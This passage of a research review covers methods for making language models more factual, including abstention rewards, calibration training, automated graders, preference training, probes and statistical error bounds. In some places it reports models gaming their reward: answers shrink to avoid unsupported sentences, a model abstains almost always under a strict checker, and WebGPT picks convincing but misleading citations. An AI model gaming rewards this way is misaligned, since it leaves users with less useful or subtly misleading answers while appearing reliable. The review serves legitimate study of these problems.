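| None beyond the released model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| SFT on true answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| SFT with "I don't know" labels | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% |
| RL, right or otherwise | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| RL, +1/0/−1 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

When answering from memory, the model trained with the +1/0/−1 reward gave 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than the released model, and only one fewer right answer. The version given supervised training on "I don't know" labels abstained about as often but gave 12 fewer right answers than the released model, because it hadn't learned which questions to abstain on. It was right on 37% of the questions it attempted, compared with 38% for the released model and 60% for the model trained with the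 reward.

This is some of the best evidence that RL does more than well-labelled imitation, but the labels were not very good. A question counted as known if the model got it right even once in 256 attempts. A question the model gets right 1% of the time would pass that test with probability 1 − 0.99²⁵⁶, or about 92%, so SFT would usually train the model to answer it confidently. Imitation might have done better with a stricter cut-off. The Qwen model had the opposite problem after the same supervised training, abstaining on 79% of the memory questions and getting only 10% right, against 19% with the +1/0/−1 reward.

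The supervised versions also transferred badly. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model trained on "I don't know" labels abstained 91% of the time. The one trained on true answers got 16% right, down from 83% before training, while the one trained with the +1/0/−1 reward got 85%. Training on answers without reasoning seems to have caused much of the drop in accuracy. Imitation alone can't explain it, because a third supervised version, which imitated the model's own successful reasoning, still got about 80% right.

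Changing the score for abstaining had the effect the break-even formula predicts. With scores of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when confidence is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively. On CRAG with documents, as the abstention score rose, the error rate fell from 26.9% to 19.4% to 15.8%, and the share of right answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% to 50.5%. Wei and colleagues prefer a score of 0, but they rank models by right answers minus wrong ones, which is exactly what that setting rewards.

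### Training for honest confidence

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani and colleagues tested RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), a method that uses their reward for honestly stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the necessary passages from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often lack the evidence it needed.

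The model trained with RLCR was almost as accurate as the one trained by RL with an ordinary outcome reward (62.1% against 63.0%), and its average gap between confidence and accuracy was much smaller, at 3 percentage points against 37. On six other test sets, which included trivia, science and mathematics, the gap was 40 points before training, 46 after RL with the outcome reward and 21 after RLCR.

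Most of the benefit came from the reward rather than from prompting the model to analyse its uncertainty. When the researchers prompted the model trained on outcomes to do this analysis before stating a confidence, its gap on HotpotQA fell only from 37 points to 34. When they prompted the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its gap was still only 9 points.

The researchers also used supervised learning to train a second 7-billion-parameter model to predict whether the first model's answers were right. Its confidence was off by 7 points on HotpotQA and 24 on the unfamiliar datasets, close to RLCR's results. RLCR needs only one model and was better at telling right answers from wrong ones on the unfamiliar datasets, with an AUROC of 0.68 against 0.58. But its confidence was still off by 21 points on those datasets, and it sometimes gave high confidence to several incompatible answers to the same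 question.

### Recall or restraint

A model can reduce its errors by recalling the right answer or by withholding the wrong one. When models answered from memory in the TruthRL experiments, the reduction came mostly from withholding wrong answers. Errors fell by more than half for both Llama and Qwen, while the share of right answers fell from 32.1% to 31.0% for Llama and from 22.7% to 18.6% for Qwen.

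The right-or-otherwise reward raised Llama's right answers to 36.7%, but the model also stopped abstaining. It was right on 37% of its attempts after training and 38% before, so it may have gained those points by guessing on questions it used to decline. Those questions were probably harder than average, so recall may still have improved slightly. With documents, the +1/0/−1 reward raised Llama's right answers by almost seven points, but Qwen's fell by one. Llama's gain could come from reading the documents better, without any change in what it remembers.

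*Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Hierarchical Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) argues that RL can improve recall. It compares models before and after RL on hierarchical knowledge such as medical codes, which a model can find by going from a broad category of disease to a narrower one and then to the code. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 24 percentage points higher on a test of medical codes than DeepSeek-V3, a related model without the same reasoning training. Instructing V3 to go through the hierarchy step by step reduced the gap to 7 points. V3 therefore already had most of the knowledge it had seemed to lack, and R1 was better at finding it.

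This fits Lambert's intuition that later training mainly draws out what a model learned in pretraining. It also suggests that recall can improve when a model can search through categories to find a fact, as with a medical code, but not when there are no categories to search, as with the opening date of an obscure bridge. The DeepSeek comparison isn't a test of factuality rewards either, because R1's training relied heavily on outcome rewards and differed from V3's in other ways.

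In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) try to improve recall earlier, by further training models that haven't yet learned to follow instructions. They argue that common facts crowd out rare ones, so a model that has read about many red shoes may call a brand's shoes red even if it has read that they're blue. They first collect the wrong answers to which a model gives the highest probability for each type of question. They then combine DPO, which makes the true answer more probable relative to these wrong ones, with ordinary next-token training on the true answer. Despite its name, the method doesn't have the model generate and score new answers as it learns.

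Liu and colleagues' method raised the accuracy of Qwen3 4B from 13.1% to 37.7% on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people, places and works. Next-token training alone reached 30.0%, and DPO alone lowered accuracy to 9.7%. Liu and colleagues repeated the roughly 13,000 PopQA questions three times for training and do not describe any held-out questions, so the gain may mostly reflect answers that the model had just been taught.

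There is still some sign that the model holds knowledge it doesn't use. Before training, the right answer was among the model's 50 most probable answers for 31.6% of the questions but came first for only 13.1%. Some of these cases are weak evidence, because a list of 50 countries or occupations will often include the right one by chance. In the other cases, a reward could in principle move the right answer up the list.

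### Rewards for single steps of reasoning

A model can also state a fact correctly when asked about it directly but get it wrong in the middle of a long chain of thought. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Error from Known Fact*, measured how often this happens. They had Qwen3 4B reason through 2,500 problems from a dataset for training reasoning. Whenever its final answer was wrong, a larger model identified the first faulty step. If the error was factual, the larger model turned the fact into a standalone question, which Qwen3 4B then answered.

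The model solved 66.3% of the problems. In 22.8%, it got a fact wrong that it got right when asked separately. In 3.8% it lacked the fact, and in 7.1% it contradicted something earlier in the text. So about two thirds of the failures apparently weren't due to missing knowledge. A different judge model gave similar shares. However, Hu and colleagues draw on the same dataset for their mathematics training, and errors about mathematical facts may have little in common with errors about dates.

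An outcome reward gives every step in a chain the same credit, so it can't single out a faulty step. Li and Ng (2025) addressed this in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* with factuality-aware step-wise policy optimisation (FSPO), which checks the steps against outside evidence and adjusts the reward accordingly. Hu and colleagues do without outside evidence. They sample eight chains for each problem and have the model judge whether each step agrees with the other chains, contradicts them or does neither. Steps that agree with the others get more credit, and agreement with a chain that reached the right answer counts four times as much as agreement with one that didn't.

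Hu and colleagues retrained FSPO under the same conditions. The table gives the average of their separate scores on three tests of factual reliability, excluding four mathematics tests.

| Training | Qwen3 4B base | Qwen3 4B instruct | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 25.2 | 42.4 | 38.9 |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 26.8 | 47.4 | 44.6 |
| FSPO | 28.0 | 47.1 | 45.1 |
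| Step-level self-consistency | 28.1 | 48.6 | 46.2 |

Ordinary GRPO accounts for at least half of each improvement. Self-consistency adds between 1.3 and 1.6 points and lengthens training by about 40%. FSPO adds a little for two models and loses a little for the third. Self-consistency does reduce the errors it was designed for. After training with it, Qwen3 4B instruct failed 16.9% of problems on a fact it had learned, down from 22.8%.

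Agreement is only a proxy for truth, because all eight chains can repeat the same misconception. The model is also an imperfect judge of contradictions. GPT-4.1 agreed with only 71% of those the base model reported and 76% of those the instruct model reported.

Step rewards have helped more when the model answers from a supplied text, because a checker can compare each sentence with that text. Nie and colleagues, who had found that outcome rewards can reinforce invented reasoning, developed FaithRL for this setting. When an answer is right, a small checking model gives each sentence of the reasoning +1 if the text supports it and −1 if it doesn't. FaithRL also cuts the reasoning off at the first unsupported sentence and has the model try again from there, so that training can compare the bad continuation with a new one.

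With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, FaithRL raised the share of supported answers from 66.2% to 79.8% and the word-overlap score for accuracy from 44.9 to 62.3. FSPO reached 69.5% and 54.2. GRPO with an outcome reward came close to FaithRL on support but lost accuracy. Both comparisons with FSPO come from researchers promoting a rival method, so they are weaker evidence about FSPO than a neutral test would be.

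### How a program grades a long answer

There is no answer key for a biography or an explanation of a disease. The grader has to work out what the answer claims and whether each claim is true. Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) automated this with a system called SAFE in *Long-form factuality in large language models*. It has four main steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into individual facts.
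2. It rewrites each fact to make sense by itself, for example by replacing "it" with the name of the bridge.
3. It sets aside facts that are irrelevant to the question.
4. For each remaining fact, it writes Google searches, reads the results and decides whether they support the fact.

The researchers compared SAFE with crowdworkers on about 16,000 facts, and the two agreed on 72%. The researchers then examined 100 of the disagreements and found SAFE right in 76. SAFE was also more than 20 times cheaper than the crowdworkers, which matters in RL because training may require grading hundreds of thousands of answers.

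SAFE did better than the crowdworkers where they disagreed, but it isn't accurate enough to be treated as the truth. It was wrong in 24 of the 100 disagreements, and disagreements made up 28% of all facts. Even if it was right every time it agreed with the crowdworkers, it misjudged about 7% of the facts (0.24 × 28%). A grader with that error rate couldn't confirm that a model makes only one error in 2,000 claims, which is roughly the rate needed to keep nearly all long answers free of errors.

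When a grader accepts false claims of a certain type, training doesn't penalize the model for making them. Suppose 10% of a model's claims are false and the grader always misses the same fifth of these. Perfect training would remove the other four fifths and leave 2% of the original claims false, but the grader would find no errors. Testing the model with the same grader would miss the remaining false claims, so the model needs an independent check.

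When the grader rejects true claims, it discourages the model from making them. Suppose it wrongly rejects 5% of true claims at random, and an answer gets no reward if any of its claims is rejected. An answer made up of 20 true claims is then rewarded only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), while one made up of 5 true claims is rewarded 77% of the time.

In an extreme short-answer example from TruthRL, Wei and colleagues replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule-based checker. The trained Llama model then abstained on about 96% of the CRAG questions and got almost none right. Its error rate was only 3.6% because it attempted so few questions. A checker that doesn't recognise valid answers when they are worded differently marks most attempts wrong, so abstaining earns more reward.

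Different graders also score the same text differently. In *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), two language models graded the same biographies, which an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model had written from memory after training. One grader rated 15.6% of them free of unsupported sentences, and the other rated 41.4% free of them.

### Saying less to score more

A model can raise a reward based on the share of true claims by leaving out the doubtful ones. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that using an automatic factuality score as the only reward made their model's answers less detailed and less relevant. They therefore combined scores for the share of claims that were supported, the amount of supported detail and the relevance of the answer. On six tests of long answers, the resulting model's hallucination rate was 23.1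 percentage points lower on average and its answers contained 23% more detail, with no loss of overall helpfulness.

Wang and colleagues tested how much each part of such a reward contributes. They trained Qwen3 4B and the DeepSeek model on 4,000 prompts, half of them with documents. For each prompt, two large models each wrote a checklist of required and optional points that a good answer should cover, and a third merged the two lists. The researchers compared rewards based on factual support, the checklist or both. The support score was 1 if the answer contained no unsupported or contradicted sentence and 0 otherwise.

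The table gives results for Qwen3 4B. The first three columns are averages over four tests of factual reliability, and the last is the share of creative-writing contests the model won against a fixed opponent.

| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist coverage | Factual sentences per answer | Creative-writing wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 | 20.8% |
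| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 | 10.8% |
| Support, detail and relevance | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 | 20.6% |
| Support and checklist | 25.8% | 48.0% | 23.0 | 18.0% |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 | 29.2% |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 | 37.6% |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of clean answers but made them shorter and less complete. Rewarding the checklist alone had the opposite effect. The support reward had a stronger effect on the DeepSeek model, cutting its factual sentences per answer from 19.4 to 8.6 and its checklist coverage from 36.4% to 16.3%.

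Part of this apparent gain in reliability comes from shorter answers, which have fewer sentences that could be wrong. On FACTS Grounding, a test in which the model answers from a document, one judge found that 85.5% of Qwen's answers were clean after training on support alone, compared with 60.8% after training on support, checklist and relevance. The answers averaged 4.6 factual sentences in the first case and 15.5 in the second. If errors are independent, both results correspond to an error rate of about 3% per sentence, down from 8% before training.

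The sizes of the rewards help explain these results. Wang and colleagues modelled their reward for support, detail and relevance on Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' approach. It gives 1 point for a clean answer and 0.1 × ln(1 + *F*) points for *F* supported sentences. Going from 10 supported sentences to 20 adds only about 0.06 points, so the extra sentences aren't worth much risk of an unsupported one. The detail score is also the same whether or not the user needed the extra sentences. After training with this reward, Qwen wrote more than before but covered less of the checklist.

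The reward that combined support, checklist and relevance was the only one that improved both models on factual support and on the two tests unlike the training data. It is

0.5*G* + 0.4*C* + 0.1*R*,

where *G* is the support score, *C* is the checklist score and *R* is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one from the untrained model. Required points make up 80% of the checklist score. If a checklist has ten required points, covering five more of them adds 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 points, while losing the support score costs 0.5. Adding the five points is therefore worthwhile if it raises the chance of an unsupported sentence by less than 32 percentage points. This keeps answers informative, but it also means that the reward sometimes favours taking a considerable risk of error.

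An all-or-nothing reward doesn't always have these side effects. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) checked answers from Qwen3 reasoning models against retrieved documents, and gave each answer 1 point if it was entirely correct and 0 otherwise. Hallucination rates on long answers fell by 39.3%, more than with supervised training or a graded reward for the share of correct claims. On short questions, the models learned to say "I don't know" and gave 44.4% fewer wrong answers on PopQA. They did no worse at mathematics, programming and following instructions, whereas the graded reward reduced the quality of the answers.

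This seems to contradict Wang and colleagues' finding that an all-or-nothing support reward did harm. The two groups used different prompts, graders and training settings, so the form of the reward can't be the only thing that matters. One plausible cause of the difference is how strictly the grader treats claims it finds no evidence for. Wang and colleagues told their grader to mark a factual sentence as unsupported unless a clear passage backed it up, which penalises true statements missing from the document.

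In early runs with the support reward, the DeepSeek model's answers shrank sharply within a few training steps, so Wang and colleagues gave a fixed penalty to any answer too short to judge. This stops a model from earning the full reward with one safe sentence, but it would also penalise a plain "I don't know". A factuality reward for long answers needs to distinguish an honest admission of ignorance from an evasive reply, for instance by checking whether the model can answer the question when sampled again.

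### Small models and familiar questions

Most of these experiments used open models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The few tests on larger models suggest that the benefit shrinks as models improve. On CRAG with documents, the +1/0/−1 reward cut the error rate of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 45.1% to 21.5%, but it cut the error rate of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model only from 27.1% to 18.2%. A stronger model starts with fewer errors, and those may be harder for it to recognise. None of these studies trained a model close in size to the largest commercial ones.

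These studies also reuse the same question sets. TruthRL, RLCR, FaithRL and step-level self-consistency all use HotpotQA for training, testing or both. HotpotQA has been public since 2018, so many of its questions may have been in the models' pretraining data. Its questions have short, settled answers, unlike many questions people ask chatbots.

Tests on other kinds of task are less common, and their results are mixed. TruthRL's gains carried over from CRAG to other question sets and to school mathematics. RLCR improved calibration on unfamiliar tasks but left a large gap between confidence and accuracy. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B to write biographies from memory, about 10% were free of unsupported sentences before training, and fewer than 1% were after training with any of the five rewards. They attribute the low scores to the model's limited knowledge of the people, which explains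 the inaccurate biographies but not why the model failed to learn to say that it couldn't write accurate ones.

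## Ways to reliability without reinforcement learning

Rewarding factuality through reinforcement learning (RL) can reduce a model's errors, but other methods may too. Developers can fine-tune a model on demonstrations matched to its knowledge, or on pairs of true and false answers. They can also leave its weights unchanged and search, select or filter when a user asks a question. If any of these methods works, it may be a counterexample to Goldberg's claim that truthful recall requires RL, although his definition of RL covers any method with an external scoring function.

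### Labelling questions by the model's own success

Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, set out a simple recipe for matched demonstrations:

1. Put each training question to the model once.
2. Compare its reply with the answer key.
3. Write a training example that contains the question, the true answer and a second question asking whether the model is sure. End it with "I am sure" if the model's own reply was right and "I am unsure" if it was wrong.
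4. Fine-tune the model on these examples in the ordinary way.

If the model dates a bridge to 1931 and the answer key gives 1932, the training example reads "1932", followed by "I am unsure". After training, the model answers first and then rates its answer, so software can hold back answers the model marks as unsure.

A single reply is a rough measure of what the model knows, since a question it gets right 60% of the time still has a 40% chance of being labelled unsure. The recipe also still trains the model on correct answers it didn't know, which can damage what it already knows. Zhang and colleagues describe a variant that replaces the answer with an expression of uncertainty, which should avoid this damage. In another variant, they asked each question ten times and labelled the half with the most varied replies as unsure, so they didn't need an answer key to sort the questions.

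The measure was average precision, which is high when a model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. On exam questions from subjects outside the training data, LLaMA 13B scored 77.4 out of 100 after R-Tuning and 67.4 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on true answers alone. On factual questions from unfamiliar domains, R-Tuning scored 13 points higher than SFT with the 13-billion-parameter model but more than 3 points lower with the 7-billion-parameter one.

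### Training a model to check its first answer

Models trained to say "I don't know" wherever they used to be wrong tend to abstain too much. Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, tried to avoid this with a method called VeriFY, which trains a model to test its first answer before committing to it. They built the training examples from a set of about 88,000 trivia questions:

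1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a related question that probes this answer, for instance by rephrasing the original.
3. The model answers the related question without seeing its first answer.
4. With that exchange in view, the model answers the original question again.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer, and if they don't, it ends with an abstention.

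The researchers kept an example only if the first answer was right and the two agreed, or if it was wrong and the two disagreed. They then fine-tuned the model to reproduce the whole sequence. False statements stayed in the examples as context but didn't count toward the training loss, so the model could learn how to check an error without learning to repeat it.

The table gives results on trivia questions held back from training. "Relabelling" means SFT with abstention as the target for each question the model had answered wrongly. "Agreement" involves no training; the model abstains when its sampled answers conflict.

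| Method | Gemma 3 4B: right | Gemma 3 4B: wrong | Llama 3.1 8B: right | Llama 3.1 8B: wrong | Qwen2.5 3B: right | Qwen2.5 3B: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 57.1% | 42.8% | 79.9% | 14.8% | 55.5% | 40.5% |
| Relabelling | 41.1% | 8.1% | 70.2% | 9.5% | 33.5% | 5.7% |
| Agreement | 52.7% | 22.5% | 58.4% | 2.1% | 14.8% | 1.7% |
| VeriFY | 51.7% | 10.4% | 75.8% | 9.7% | 52.2% | 19.1% |

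Across the eight models tested, this version of VeriFY removed between 34% and 76% of the wrong answers and lost between one and six right answers per 100 questions. The paper's abstract gives a lower range of 9.7% to 53.3% for the reduction in hallucinations, which doesn't match the results table. Relabelling removed more errors from the two smaller models in the table, but they also lost 16 and 22 right answers per 100 questions.

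Altinisik and colleagues also swapped examples between models. Gemma 2 9B abstained on about 15% of questions after training on examples built from its own answers, but on only 1.5% after training on examples built from a Qwen model's answers. Examples from a smaller Gemma model worked almost as well as its own. This supports Schulman and Goldberg's premise that demonstrations of doubt have to fit the model being trained, and shows that developers can meet this condition with supervised training.

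VeriFY's filter discards every question on which the model gave the same wrong answer twice, so the training data contain no examples of misconceptions that the model repeats. The method helps less on harder questions. On HotpotQA, 46% of the answers that Gemma 2 9B attempted were still wrong after training, down from 56% before. The model also has to write out its check before each answer, which makes every reply longer.

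VeriFY is the best counterexample to the narrow claim that only RL can teach a model to withhold answers it doesn't know. Its last step is imitation, and it removed many errors with little loss of recall. Goldberg's broad definition of RL can still include it, since the model's answers were scored against an answer key before training began.

### Learning from pairs of answers

For direct preference optimisation (DPO), a program can supply the pairs of answers without human judges. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had a model write ten biographies of each of 296 well-known people and six answers to each of several questions about 150 medical conditions. GPT-3.5 split every text into claims. The researchers then scored the claims in one of two ways:

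- A fact-checking program looked for support on Wikipedia.
- GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and the model answered it 20 times. The share of replies that gave the most common answer served as the score, so no reference text was necessary.

In each pair of texts written for the same prompt, the one with the higher average score counted as the better answer. Ten biographies of one person yield up to 45 such pairs. The table shows the average number of claims per answer for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

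| Training | Biographies: right | Biographies: wrong | Medical answers: right | Medical answers: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.2 | 5.2 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| RLHF (Llama 2 Chat) | 19.0 | 6.4 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| DPO with the fact-checker's scores | 17.1 | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.5 |
| DPO with the confidence scores | 11.3 | 2.1 | 11.4 | 4.8 |

Training with the fact-checker's scores led to fewer wrong claims and more right ones than SFT, so the model did not improve just by saying less. Training with the confidence scores also reduced errors here, but it led to slightly more wrong medical claims from the older Llama 1. Because the same kind of fact-checker guided the training and measured the result, Tian and colleagues asked people to check some of Llama 1's answers against Wikipedia. By their count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85% for the biographies and from 66% to 84% for the medical answers.

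Training that scores each answer as a whole treats any false sentences in the better answer as good examples. *Mask-DPO* (2025) scores each sentence instead, and trains only on the correct sentences in the better answer and the incorrect ones in the worse answer.

Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, started instead from a public collection of preferences about other models' answers. GPT-4o-mini labelled each answer as factual or not. Where the preferred answer was false and the rejected one true, the researchers swapped them. They also added false answers written for the purpose, and trained on about 45,000 pairs with the loss

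−ln σ(β(*m* − λΔ*h*)).

Here σ is the function that turns a score difference into a probability, and β is a constant. The margin *m* is how much training has increased the model's preference for the better answer over the worse one. Δ*h* is 1 if only the worse answer is false and 0 otherwise. With λ set at 100, the loss stays high until the model very strongly favours the true answer.

This method, called F-DPO, cut Qwen3 8B's hallucination rate from 42.4% to 8.4%, while ordinary DPO on the uncorrected preferences cut it only to 30.2%. For Qwen2 7B, ordinary DPO raised the rate from 18.2% to 23.8%, while F-DPO lowered it to 8.2%. Preferences that reward style over truth can evidently increase hallucination even without RL. One model, Gemma 2 2B, hallucinated slightly more after F-DPO (11.6%) than before training (9.8%).

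These rates are the share of answers that GPT-4o-mini, which also labelled the training data, scored below 5 out of 10. Its scores correlated at 0.8 with human assessments of a sample, but it can miss errors about obscure facts that it can't recall either. The training pairs also don't reflect which facts Qwen3 can recall. Better scores from this judge are therefore weak evidence that Qwen3 has learned to say it doesn't know when it can't recall the answer.

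### Is preference training reinforcement learning?

Researchers who use DPO disagree on whether it is RL. Tian and colleagues call their method preference-based reinforcement learning, and *TIAR* (2026) classes preference learning for abstention as offline RL, meaning RL on a fixed set of answers. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) contrasts DPO with RL because DPO needs no separate reward model.

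Tian and colleagues scored answers sampled from a model and adjusted the model toward the better ones, which is close to what Goldberg recommended. Their samples came from Llama 1 even when they trained Llama 2, so Llama 2 was trained on feedback about a closely related model's answers. The results therefore show that developers can skip the resource-intensive cycle of sampling and updating, but not that they can skip scoring. F-DPO departs further from Goldberg's argument, because the answers it scores need not come from the model being trained.

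It isn't settled whether pairs of good and bad answers teach more than good answers alone. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), SFT and DPO used the same data and training budget. The SFT model picked the better of two legal answers 60.3% of the time and the DPO model 72.7%. However, DPO trains models to choose between two answers, and the test did not ask the models to write any. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) found that SFT on the good answers alone matched ORPO, another preference method, at filling gaps in computer code. DPO performed far worse, partly because it pushed the model to write past the end of the gap.

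### Choosing the best of many answers

Developers can also improve answers by sampling several and showing the user only the best. If each answer has an independent 10% chance of being right, 64 attempts will include at least one right answer 99.9% of the time, but it is hard to recognise which answers are right.

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, compared RL with selecting the best of many answers. They gave GPT-3 a text-based web browser and fine-tuned it to imitate people using the browser to answer questions, with about 6,000 examples. They then trained a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers, and used it either for RL or to pick the best of 64 answers. People preferred the selected answers to the imitation model's 68% of the time, and preferred the RL model's answers to the imitation model's 58% of the time. Combining RL with selection was little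 better than selection alone.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why selection may work better than RL. Selection lets the system visit many more websites and judge what it found afterwards. The reward model was trained mainly on answers from imitation models and selection, so RL may have exploited its mistakes more easily. RL also makes a model's answers less varied, which leaves less to select from. Careful tuning of the imitation model alone closed much of its initial gap with the RL model, so any comparison with a poorly tuned imitation model will overstate the benefit of RL.

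The experiment shows that a reward model can improve answers without being used to change the language model's weights. It doesn't show that selection is better than RL at removing falsehoods, because it measured preference, which combined accuracy with coherence and usefulness. A selector trained on human choices shares RLHF's bias toward convincing answers. Selection also multiplies the compute needed for every answer, whereas RL uses most of its compute during training.

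### Answering with search

Goldberg's argument is about recall from memory, so a model that finds the answer in a document doesn't refute it. Search may still make the problem he describes matter less in practice.

Evaluators preferred WebGPT's selected answers to those of its human demonstrators in 56% of comparisons. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, 75% of its answers were true and 54% were both true and informative. It beat GPT-3 on both measures. But GPT-3, given a prompt that encouraged caution, replied "I have no comment" to 49% of the questions, while WebGPT almost always tried to answer. When asked whether dreaming of something and making a wish leads to success, WebGPT drew on an unreliable source and replied that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

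Giving newer models documents doesn't always reduce their errors either. In the TruthRL experiments, the released Llama model answered more questions correctly with documents than from memory, but it also abstained less, so it gave about as many wrong answers.

A cited source can also be real but not support the claim. It may make a weaker claim, cover only half of the sentence, or concern a different person with the same name. Nakano and colleagues found that WebGPT's remaining fabrications were typically mistakes in paraphrasing or combining sources. They warned that their training encouraged the model to pick references that labellers would find convincing, even if these misrepresented the evidence as a whole. Citations make an answer look more authoritative, so users may find such errors harder to notice than unsourced ones.

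A program can easily confirm that a link works, but it has to compare the sentence with the cited passage to catch an unsupported claim, and look for evidence elsewhere to catch a selective one. Search replaces some errors of memory with errors in reading and selecting evidence. The HalluHard benchmark measures the errors that remain by testing models with and without search.

### Measuring agreement between answers

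Without search or further training, a system can ask the model the same question several times and abstain if the answers conflict. In Altinisik and colleagues' tests, this cut Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers from 22.0% to 11.3% and lost three right answers per 100 questions. But Qwen2.5 3B's share of right answers fell from 55.5% to 14.8%. The researchers observed that smaller Qwen and Llama models often couldn't judge whether their own answers were consistent, and suggested using a more capable model for that step.

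Counting agreement is harder than it looks because answers can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group the answers by meaning before measuring how spread out they are. If *p*(*c*) is the share of answers with meaning *c*, the semantic entropy is

*H* = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*).

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers about the date of a bridge, of which eight mean 1932, one means 1931 and one means 1928. The entropy over these meanings is about 0.64. If the ten answers were spread evenly over five dates, the entropy would be ln 5, or 1.61. A method that compared only the wording would count ten different answers in both cases, for an entropy of ln 10, or 2.30. The system abstains when the entropy over meanings is above a chosen limit.

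A simpler measure than entropy is the share of answers in the largest group, which is 80% in the example with eight matching dates. Tian and colleagues compared models trained on scores from each measure. Training with the largest group's share produced more accurate biographies (84% of claims were right, against 81% with entropy), but training with entropy produced more accurate medical answers (71% against 67%).

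Both measures need several samples for every question, and neither can detect a mistake that the model makes every time.

Training can build some of this information into the model. Zhang and colleagues found that labelling training questions by the spread of the model's answers worked better than filtering by the same spread at test time, and it avoided the repeated sampling that filtering requires.

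### Reading and changing a model's internal state

A probe looks for signs of error inside the model, so it can work from a single answer. It is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, the numbers that it computes between reading the prompt and producing the next token. In its simplest form, the probe estimates the chance that a statement is false as

σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *h* is the list of activations, and *w* and *b* are weights learned from examples of true and false statements. According to Altinisik and colleagues, Obeso and colleagues (2025) used light probes of this kind to flag invented names and other entities in long answers while the model was still writing.

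*Features as Rewards* (2026) pairs a detection probe with a model trained to correct or retract doubtful statements. With a supervised version of the model, intervening during the answer cut hallucinations by 39.4%. The model's tendency to hallucinate hardly changed, so the improvement came from catching errors and correcting or retracting them.

Steering changes the activations directly. The developer finds a direction *v* that runs from activations on false statements toward those on true ones, and adds a multiple of it as the model writes:

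*h*′ = *h* + α*v*.

Tian and colleagues tested one such method, inference-time intervention, on the SFT version of Llama 2. It raised correct claims per biography from 12.2 to 18.5, but also raised wrong claims slightly, from 5.2 to 5.8. On medical questions, wrong claims fell from 6.8 to 4.1. Preference training with the fact-checker's scores left fewer errors on both tasks.

DOLA chooses tokens by contrasting the predictions of different layers of the model. Added to preference training, it cut wrong claims per biography from 3.8 to 2.0 for Llama 1 but raised them from 2.0 to 2.7 for Llama 2. Probes and steering are therefore a useful addition to training, and they add little to the time an answer takes. But they require examples labeled as true or false and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give to outside users of their largest models. A direction that separates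 truth from falsehood in biographies may also work poorly in medicine.

### Abstaining with a statistical guarantee

Semantic entropy or a probe's output gives each answer a score, and developers still have to decide when a score is too doubtful. They can choose a threshold on one set of questions and then test it on a fresh set with known answers. If the system answers *n* of these without a mistake, the upper limit on its true error rate, with 95% confidence, is

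1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a system makes no mistakes in 300 answers, the one-sided 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is about 1%. With three mistakes, the limit rises to about 2.6%. Showing with the same confidence that a system errs on no more than one claim in 2,000 would take roughly 6,000 claims without an error.

The guarantee covers only the answers the system gives. A system with an uninformative score might have to abstain on almost every question to meet the target. The guarantee also assumes that users ask the same kinds of questions as those in the test, and that the errors are independent. Conformal prediction, a family of methods that give related guarantees, makes a similar assumption about new questions.

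Even when the assumption holds, the limit applies to the average error rate across all questions. A model with an overall error rate of 1% could be wrong 10% of the time in a subject that makes up a tenth of the questions. A hospital or law firm with a narrow and stable set of questions could find the limit more useful than a general benchmark score. The limit is far less informative for a public chatbot whose users can ask about anything.

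### What each route needs

| Route | Labels or references | Grader | Repeated sampling | Access to the model's weights or activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT matched to the model | Answer key; agreement can replace it for sorting questions | Comparison with the key | Once or more per question before training | Yes |
| VeriFY | Answer key | Larger models | Several answers per question before training | Yes |
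| Preference pairs | Reference text, human preferences or the model's own confidence | Fact-checker, language model or confidence score | Before training; F-DPO can use existing answers | Yes |
| Best of many answers | Human comparisons or another source of scores | Reward model | For every question | No, for the selection itself |
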